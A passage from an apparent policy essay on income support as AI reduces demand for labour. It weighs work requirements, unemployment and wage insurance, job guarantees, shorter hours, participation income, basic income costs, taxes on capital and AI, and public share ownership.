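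The most serious objection to the inheritance argument is that inherited knowledge produces no food until somebody uses it. Present workers could fairly say that the surfer has inherited a share of the knowledge but not of what they produce with it. Automation undermines this objection, because machines that farm and cook without people need hardly any present labour to turn that knowledge into meals. The inheritance argument therefore gets stronger as machines do more, while the argument based on job rents eventually gets weaker.

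### Merit and the ownership of machines

Van Parijs and Simon claim that people without jobs own a share of society's wealth. The popular automation argument does not claim this, and Nieswandt regards it as much less radical than it seems. People can live on their own work, on capital or on payments from the state. Most people think capital income is deserved and state payments are not, although in both cases someone else does the work. In the automation argument, workers who lose their jobs receive money because they need it and cannot earn it, which is also the reason for today's welfare benefits. The owners of the robots keep their right to everything the robots make.

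In a shorter article for the World Economic Forum, *The Automation Argument for a basic income. Does it add up?*, Nieswandt compares a labour market without enough jobs to a game of musical chairs, in which it would be cynical to call the people left standing free riders. But excusing only them assumes that people with jobs deserve what they get. Nieswandt doubts this because pay does not depend on how burdensome the work is. If it did, cleaners and construction workers would be among the best paid.

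Nieswandt is right that the automation argument does not address who should own robots, but this does not make it a bad argument for dropping work tests. Someone can think that people should not have to search for jobs that do not exist and still have no opinion on ownership. Whether the case for a payment rests on need or ownership matters more for the terms of the payment. A payment based on need can shrink or stop when the need does, so officials have a reason to check whether people still need it. A payment based on ownership goes to everyone, including people who could easily find work.

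The philosopher G. A. Cohen, on whom Nieswandt draws, questioned whether the work people now do is as necessary as it seems. Cohen argued that capitalism "brings society to the threshold of abundance and locks the door" because it turns gains in productivity into more output instead of more free time. The shoe factory example illustrates a similar point. Firms spend heavily on advertising their products, but hardly anyone pays for advertisements urging workers to ask for shorter hours.

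If Cohen is right, people deciding together might not have chosen to produce more goods, and this weakens a claimant's duty to take any job on offer. But workers in rich countries have taken some of their gains as shorter hours and longer retirement, and many would rather have more goods than more free time. Cohen's argument supports laws that give people more choice over their hours at least as well as it supports paying those who choose not to work at all.

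### What work gives people besides pay

Some people defend work requirements as good for claimants. In 1933 Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. After the closure, villagers had far more time to read but borrowed only about half as many library books, and many men lost track of how they spent their days. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a daily structure, contact with others, a shared purpose and a place in society, whether or not they enjoy it.

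Later research confirms that unemployment does harm. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser's *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009) combined more than 300 studies and found that 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of employed people. Part of the gap exists because people in poor health are more likely to lose their jobs, but studies that follow the same people over time also find that losing a job worsens their mental health and finding one improves it. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann's *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998) found that life satisfaction among Germans who lost their jobs fell by much more than their loss of income could explain.

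Money alone may not repair the damage of being without work. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), ran an experiment with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Some received a weekly payment, and others received the same amount for doing a simple job. The job improved well-being substantially more than the cash did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working temporarily without pay.

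These workers had accepted an offer, so the experiment supports offering people jobs but does not show that forcing them to work would do them good. There is some evidence that it would. Melike Wulfgramm found in 2011 that unemployed Germans in "one-euro jobs", a form of workfare, were more satisfied with their lives than other unemployed people. But a requirement to search for work doesn't provide colleagues or a structured day unless people find a job, and when jobs are scarce it mainly leads to rejections.

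Part of the harm of unemployment comes from the expectation that adults should work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they reached retirement, although their daily lives hardly changed. They were no longer expected to have a job. If this explains much of the distress, strict conditions could make it worse by reminding claimants of a duty they cannot fulfil. The surfer, who does not want a job, may not feel this distress.

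People may also need little paid work to get these benefits. Using British data, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found in *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019) that up to eight hours of paid work a week brought the mental health benefits of a job, and that longer hours brought no further benefit. If this holds generally, a country with little work left could protect more people by sharing that work than by making everyone compete for full-time jobs.

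### Unpaid care as a contribution

White's principle requires a contribution, and many contributions are unpaid. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work a day, equivalent to two billion people working full time, and that women do three-quarters of it. Anderson and White both count such care as a contribution. A rule that recognises only paid work would treat someone who looks after a disabled parent for 50 hours a week as idle. If two neighbours paid each other for looking after each other's parents, both would satisfy the rule, although neither parent would receive any more care.

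The Medicaid rule's exemptions for parents and its allowance for voluntary work deal with part of the problem. But a government that counts every kind of contribution must either inspect family life or believe what people say. Hours of care are harder to prove than the hours of paid work that many people in Arkansas failed to document. Allègre suggests presuming that claimants contribute and penalising only obvious refusals.

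If care counts as a contribution, someone whom no firm will hire can still do something useful, such as helping a neighbour wash and dress. Reciprocity could therefore justify asking for a contribution long after it stopped making sense to ask for job applications, at least until machines did those tasks too and people were content to let them. But Segall (2005), in *Unconditional welfare benefits and the principle of reciprocity*, doubts that reciprocity alone can justify a work requirement. What people owe in return depends on which distribution of income is fair to begin with, so Van Parijs and White would disagree about the surfer even if both accepted reciprocity.

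### How job scarcity changes the case for conditions

Job scarcity weakens several arguments for work conditions. The fairness argument for compulsory job search fails for people who cannot find suitable work. The argument that conditions raise output loses force when an extra applicant does little to increase the number of jobs filled. The claim that conditions are good for claimants also weakens, since an unsuccessful search brings few of the benefits of work. If machines came to produce nearly everything, the worry that a country could not survive if everyone stopped working would also disappear.

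Even if jobs are scarce, people who can do useful unpaid work may still owe it in return for income, so scarcity weakens the case for requiring a job more than the case for requiring some contribution. Cost and fairness to taxpayers also remain reasons to restrict benefits somewhat, though a government can limit benefits by income instead of by work, and can tax the owners of machines instead of wages.

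Step 3 therefore holds in a limited form. Where there are clearly too few suitable jobs, governments should stop making benefits depend on finding or seeking one. Anyone who also wants to pay people who turn down suitable work has to accept Van Parijs's claim about shared assets, the inheritance argument, or the view that nobody should go hungry for refusing to contribute.

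## Proposed forms of income support and what they cost

*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes that the form of income support should depend on the demand for labour. If AI causes only short spells of unemployment, the state should insure people against lost income and help them move to other work. If it causes large and lasting joblessness, the state should guarantee an income and put less effort into promoting employment.

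Nobody knows which of these will happen. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, argues for helping workers now despite this uncertainty. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups the possible policies as brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Income support is a buffer because it softens the loss of a job without slowing or redirecting AI.

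### Search conditions and unemployment insurance

Job-search conditions suit a labour market with plenty of unfilled jobs, although even there they cut off support to many people who comply with them. Relaxing the conditions as the labour market weakens makes sense.

The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, applies a similar idea to unemployment insurance, which would expand automatically when layoffs spike. That trigger would have missed most of what has happened since 2022, because employers have cut hiring more than they have laid people off. A trigger based on how long people in an occupation take to find work would have responded.

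American unemployment insurance usually replaces about half of a laid-off worker's pay, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. It is designed for workers who can find a suitable job in that time. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that the system already exists and that officials don't need to work out whether AI caused a layoff. But six months may be too short for someone who has to learn a new occupation. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that widespread displacement would require other responses.

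People qualify through past earnings, so a graduate who has never been hired gets nothing. Yet young people looking for a first office job have had the clearest losses so far. Freelancers often don't qualify either. For people who lose a job, Edwards (2026) sees health insurance as the main obstacle, because workers who had it through their employer must then pay the employer's share as well as their own. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting unions run jobless benefits and retraining, partly so that more workers come into contact with unions.

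### Insurance against lower pay

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. A clerk who earned 70,000 dollars and now earns 50,000 might receive half the difference, 10,000 dollars a year, for two years. The United States paid this to workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade, through its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, until Congress let it lapse in 2022.

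Wage insurance depends on some other occupation hiring, though at lower pay. Workers get the money only after starting a new job, which rewards going back to work. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate by Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run.

Wage insurance is also cheap. If three million people received 10,000 dollars each in a year, it would cost 30 billion dollars, which is about 0.1 per cent of GDP, or 175 dollars for each member of the labour force. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) proposed wage insurance when office jobs were moving abroad. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes insurance for workers affected by AI.

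The main weakness is that it is hard to decide who qualifies. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the trade programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. Proving that AI ended a job could be harder still, since a firm may buy an AI system, lose a client and cut staff in the same month. Covering every laid-off worker avoids the problem but costs more. It may also seem unfair that, of two colleagues who each earn 50,000 dollars, only the one who used to earn more gets a payment.

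Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, oppose any expansion of the safety net, arguing that earlier programmes failed and new ones could leave millions of workers idle. This objection is stronger against long-lasting benefits for people out of work than against wage insurance, which pays only people who have found a job.

### Wage top-ups

The US earned income tax credit (EITC) pays a low-paid parent with two children up to about 7,000 dollars a year on top of their earnings. Top-ups like this are designed for an economy that has enough jobs but where those jobs pay too little. They do nothing for people without work. They also draw more people into the labour market, which pushes wages down, so employers can capture part of the money. Jesse Rothstein estimated in *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?* (2010) that a dollar spent on the credit raises after-tax incomes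 by only 73 cents, compared with 1.39 dollars for a negative income tax. The negative income tax raises incomes more because it leads people to work less, so employers have to pay more.

Governments could also make workers cheaper to employ. Dynan and colleagues calculate that abolishing American payroll taxes would cut labour costs by roughly 15 per cent. That could protect a worker if a machine were 10 per cent cheaper, but not if it were 80 per cent cheaper.

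### Guaranteed jobs

Under a job guarantee, the government employs anyone who cannot find work. The premise is that employers want too few workers while plenty of useful work remains undone. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (October 2026) reported that the Democratic congresswoman Ayanna Pressley had reintroduced a resolution calling for one, with locally run jobs that pay at least $25 an hour.

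At 25 dollars an hour, a full-time job costs 52,000 dollars a year in wages. Hiring all 7.1 million unemployed Americans would cost about 370 billion dollars, or 490 billion if benefits, supervision and materials add a third. But 25 dollars is close to the median American wage, which was 23.80 dollars an hour in May 2024, so millions of people in private jobs could gain by switching. If 20 million people joined, the cost including the added third would be nearly 1.4 trillion dollars, or 4.5 per cent of GDP. A lower wage would draw fewer people from private employers but would help those who joined less.

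Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, makes a broader case for jobs over cash. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) thinks proposals for basic income, "AI dividends" and equal shares in AI companies undervalue the purpose and company people get from work and leave out how full employment raises wages. Sperling also thinks these policies would probably use up money that could create jobs. Irwin and Brown report that Sperling would spend AI revenue on jobs in care, education and public services. However, Sperling condemns work requirements that make people fill in "form after form" to keep their health cover, and wants the state to recognise care as work.

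Sperling cites data showing that men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, a 1930s jobs programme, lived longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives. They were mostly young and went on to work in a booming economy, so the figure is weak evidence about older people whose occupations machines are taking over. Public opinion supports Sperling more clearly. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans how best to provide incomes if machines did almost all paid work. Thirty-nine per cent chose guaranteed public jobs and 31 per cent chose a monthly payment to every adult.

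The main difficulty with a job guarantee is finding suitable work. Construction now needs more skill and equipment than it did in the 1930s, so Dynan and colleagues suggest caring for children and old people, which many families cannot afford. But someone who has lost an accounting job may be bad at care work, and a programme that guarantees jobs cannot easily dismiss people. A guarantee does, however, let officials test whether someone is willing to work by offering them a real job.

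### Shorter hours

Governments can also shorten the work week to spread the remaining work among more people. If 100 people work 40 hours a week and a law cuts the week to 35, the same total hours would employ 114 people. This makes sense if employers want only a limited number of hours, but if jobs are plentiful, the country produces less.

Shortening the work week may reduce the total hours worked, because workers usually want the same weekly pay, which makes each hour more expensive. Jennifer Hunt found in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (1999) that when German unions negotiated shorter weeks from 1985, hourly pay rose enough to make up for the lost hours. Total hours fell, and employment may have fallen too.

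Dynan and colleagues consider lowering the pension age as another way to free up jobs if there is a permanent shortage of work. This too depends on whether people without work can do the jobs that become vacant, since a laid-off copywriter can't replace a retiring electrician.

### Participation income

In "The Case for a Participation Income" (1996), the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed that the state pay everyone who contributes to society through a job, job search, education, care for relatives or approved voluntary work. People who are retired, ill or disabled would also qualify. Atkinson hoped that requiring a contribution would win political support for this compromise, which is close to a basic income. The design fits a country where many people cannot find suitable jobs but there is plenty of useful unpaid work.

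The main weakness is checking who qualifies. Almost everyone would meet the condition, so officials could turn away more people who qualify than people who don't, as happened in Arkansas. Accepting people's own statements would avoid these errors, but the condition would then exclude almost nobody.

### The cost of a basic income

The gross cost of a basic income, before any savings or new taxes, depends on the size of the payment and how many people get it:

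$$\frac{\text{gross cost}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{\text{payment}}{\text{GDP per head}} \times \text{share of people paid}.$$

A payment of 25 per cent of GDP per head to 78 per cent of the population therefore costs 19.5 per cent of GDP. In the United States, adults make up about 78 per cent of the population. GDP in 2025 was about 30.8 trillion dollars for 342 million people, or 90,000 dollars each, which gives these costs:

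| Yearly payment | Who gets it | Share of GDP per head | Gross cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | Adults | 13.3% | $3.2 trillion | 10.4% |
| $15,000 | Adults | 16.7% | $4.0 trillion | 13.0% |
| $15,000 | Everyone | 16.7% | $5.1 trillion | 16.7% |
| $22,500 | Adults | 25.0% | $6.0 trillion | 19.5% |

Dynan and colleagues note that 15,000 dollars is slightly below the poverty line for a single person, and that paying it to everyone would cost nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Paying it only to adults would still cost about eight times as much as giving every unemployed person one of the jobs Pressley proposes.

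The gross cost of the scheme is larger than its net cost, the amount that moves from some people to others, because most people would also help to pay for it. Suppose Ann has no income, Ben earns 60,000 dollars and Carla earns 120,000. Each receives 15,000, and a 25 per cent tax on earnings raises the 45,000 this costs. Ann gains 15,000, Ben pays as much as he receives, and Carla loses 15,000. The net cost is 15,000, a third of the gross cost.

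A negative income tax with a guarantee of 15,000 dollars and a 25 per cent withdrawal rate would leave Ann, Ben and Carla each with the same income as under the other scheme, but only Ann's payment would appear in the budget. The large gross figure is therefore partly a result of bookkeeping. Under both schemes, though, Ben and Carla still lose 25 cents more of each extra dollar they earn.

A basic income could also replace some existing benefits. On rough figures, deducting up to 15,000 dollars from each adult's Social Security and abolishing SNAP, the EITC and Supplemental Security Income (a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled) would save about 1.2 trillion dollars a year. After these savings, paying every adult 15,000 dollars would cost an extra 2.8 trillion a year, or 9 per cent of GDP. The income that Americans report on tax returns comes to a little over half of GDP, so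 a flat tax on that income would have to take roughly 16 cents more of every dollar to cover the cost.

These savings come largely from poor people. A single mother with two children who earns 20,000 dollars might now get about 7,000 from the EITC and 6,000 from SNAP. Replacing both with a 15,000 dollar payment would give her 2,000 more, but she would pay 3,200 in new tax, leaving her 1,200 worse off. A childless couple with the same earnings would gain more than 20,000. Paying children too would correct this, but it would cost another 1.1 trillion dollars.

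AEI's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026) opposes basic income for the reasons in its title. In the cash trials, most recipients kept working, but they paid no extra tax, so the trials are weak evidence of whether people would keep working under a scheme that adds 16 percentage points to everyone's tax rate. If AI doubled GDP per head, paying each adult $15,000 would cost 6.5 per cent of GDP, but the government would still have to collect the money from whoever received the extra income.

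### Raising money as wages shrink

Governments raise much of their money from wages. American payroll taxes alone bring in about a third of federal revenue. If the share of national income paid to workers falls, this revenue shrinks just as more people need support.

Suppose a country earns 100, of which 60 goes to workers who pay 30 per cent tax and 40 to owners of capital who pay 15 per cent. The government collects 18 + 6 = 24. If the labour share halves, so that workers receive 30 and owners 70, the government collects 9 + 10.5 = 19.5, although the country is as rich as before. National income would have to grow by 23 per cent to restore the old revenue.

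Dynan and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared two scenarios for the next 30 years. In one, AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point, and the gains go to the richest fifth of households as both pay and capital income. In the other, AI raises it by a full point, 6 per cent fewer people work, and all the gains go to owners of capital. In both scenarios, federal debt ends up lower than currently projected by 49 per cent of GDP, even though the increase in productivity growth is twice as large in the second.

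This is because they assume a 15 per cent tax rate on the extra capital income, compared with 25.9 per cent on the richest fifth's income in general. At 25.9 per cent, the faster growth would reduce debt by 94 per cent of GDP. These figures exclude any new support for people who lose their jobs.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, study how taxes would have to change as AI improves. In their model, workers AI can replace move to other tasks at lower pay, while the wages of people who build AI rise faster than GDP. Taxing the builders can leave all workers at least as well off as before AI. The table illustrates this with invented figures for two groups of equal size who each earned 100 before AI.

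| Stage | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of AI builders | Tax that restores the others to 100 | Tax that shares the gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 110 | 9% | 9% |
| Middle | 60 | 200 | 20% | 35% |
| Late | 20 | 1,000 | 8% | 49% |

Protecting people's old standard of living takes a tax that rises and then falls, while sharing the gains equally takes one that keeps rising.

If a single company controls AI, the government could tax its profits instead. Jackson and Kanik find that at first these profits grow more slowly than the losses of replaceable workers, so a profit tax alone cannot pay for the transfers. Later the profits overtake the losses and the tax is enough. The model assumes that people work the same hours whatever the tax, so it leaves out the main drawback of taxing wages, which is that people may work less.

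Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, are less hopeful about taxing AI itself. In their framework, production needs both machines and instructions, and the instructions can come from people or AI. Once AI can give all the instructions, machines such as data centres and robots become the bottleneck, and nearly all income goes to their owners. A "token tax" on the use of AI models could reduce inequality at first, but its effect fades as AI software's share of income shrinks towards zero. A tax on capital that pays for a basic income continues to reduce inequality, provided the payment grows with capital income.

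The two papers differ mainly on whether AI companies keep their market power. If one company can keep charging high prices for its models, its profits remain worth taxing. If competition makes AI software cheap, most of the taxable income comes from the hardware.

Taxes on capital have drawbacks too. Owners can move investment abroad unless countries coordinate, and a high rate may discourage the investment that growth depends on. Growiec and colleagues cannot estimate that loss, because they assume that households save enough to keep the economy growing. They also cite Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who favour taxes on consumption while labour's share of income is falling, because a constant rate does not discourage saving. Such taxes could fail later if AI systems used much of what the economy produces for purposes other than human consumption.

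### Shared ownership of capital

A government could make everyone an owner of shares instead of taxing owners every year. It could hold the shares in a public fund that pays dividends, as Alaska does with its oil money, or put them into individual accounts, an idea known as universal basic capital. This makes most sense if profits are going to replace wages as the main source of income. If they don't, the dividends will be small but people will still have their wages, so the shares work as insurance against automation.

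A fund that paid every American adult a living income of 15,000 dollars a year would need 100 trillion dollars of shares, or 375,000 dollars per person, assuming a return of 4 per cent after inflation. The total is nearly one and a half times the value of all listed American companies. A fund holding a tenth of those companies' shares, worth about 7 trillion dollars, would pay each adult about 1,050 dollars a year at the same return.

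The main weakness is therefore how to get the shares. Dynan and colleagues warn that borrowing to buy them is a bet with public money, and that requiring AI companies to hand them over means defining an AI company. But they think politicians would find it harder to give up public shares than to cut a tax. Companies that try hard to reduce their taxes do so to pay their shareholders more, and the public would be one of those shareholders. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again.

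### Which design fits which labour market

Jobs may be plentiful, scarce for some groups, such as entry-level office workers, or scarce for nearly everyone because machines do almost all the work.

| Design | Jobs plentiful | Jobs scarce for some groups | Little human work wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-search conditions | Reasonable if combined with help | Lift them for the groups affected | No purpose |
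| Unemployment insurance | Covers short gaps between jobs | Needs longer benefits and cover for new entrants | Runs out before people find work |
| Wage insurance | Helps people who have to change occupation | Works if other occupations are hiring | Few new jobs to insure |
| Wage top-ups | Raise low pay | Miss people without work | Become a benefit with a work requirement |
| Job guarantee | Competes with private employers | Strongest case, if the work is useful | Works only where people still prefer human help |
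| Shorter hours | Reduce output that people want | Help only if others can do the same jobs | Share out the work that remains |
| Participation income | Supports carers, but is hard to check | Supports people who do useful unpaid work | Loses its point as useful tasks run out |
| Basic income | Needs high taxes and reduces work somewhat | Pays many people who don't need it | Fits well if taxes on capital pay for it |
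| Shared ownership of capital | Pays little, but is a good time to start | Adds a little to other support | Could become the main source of income |
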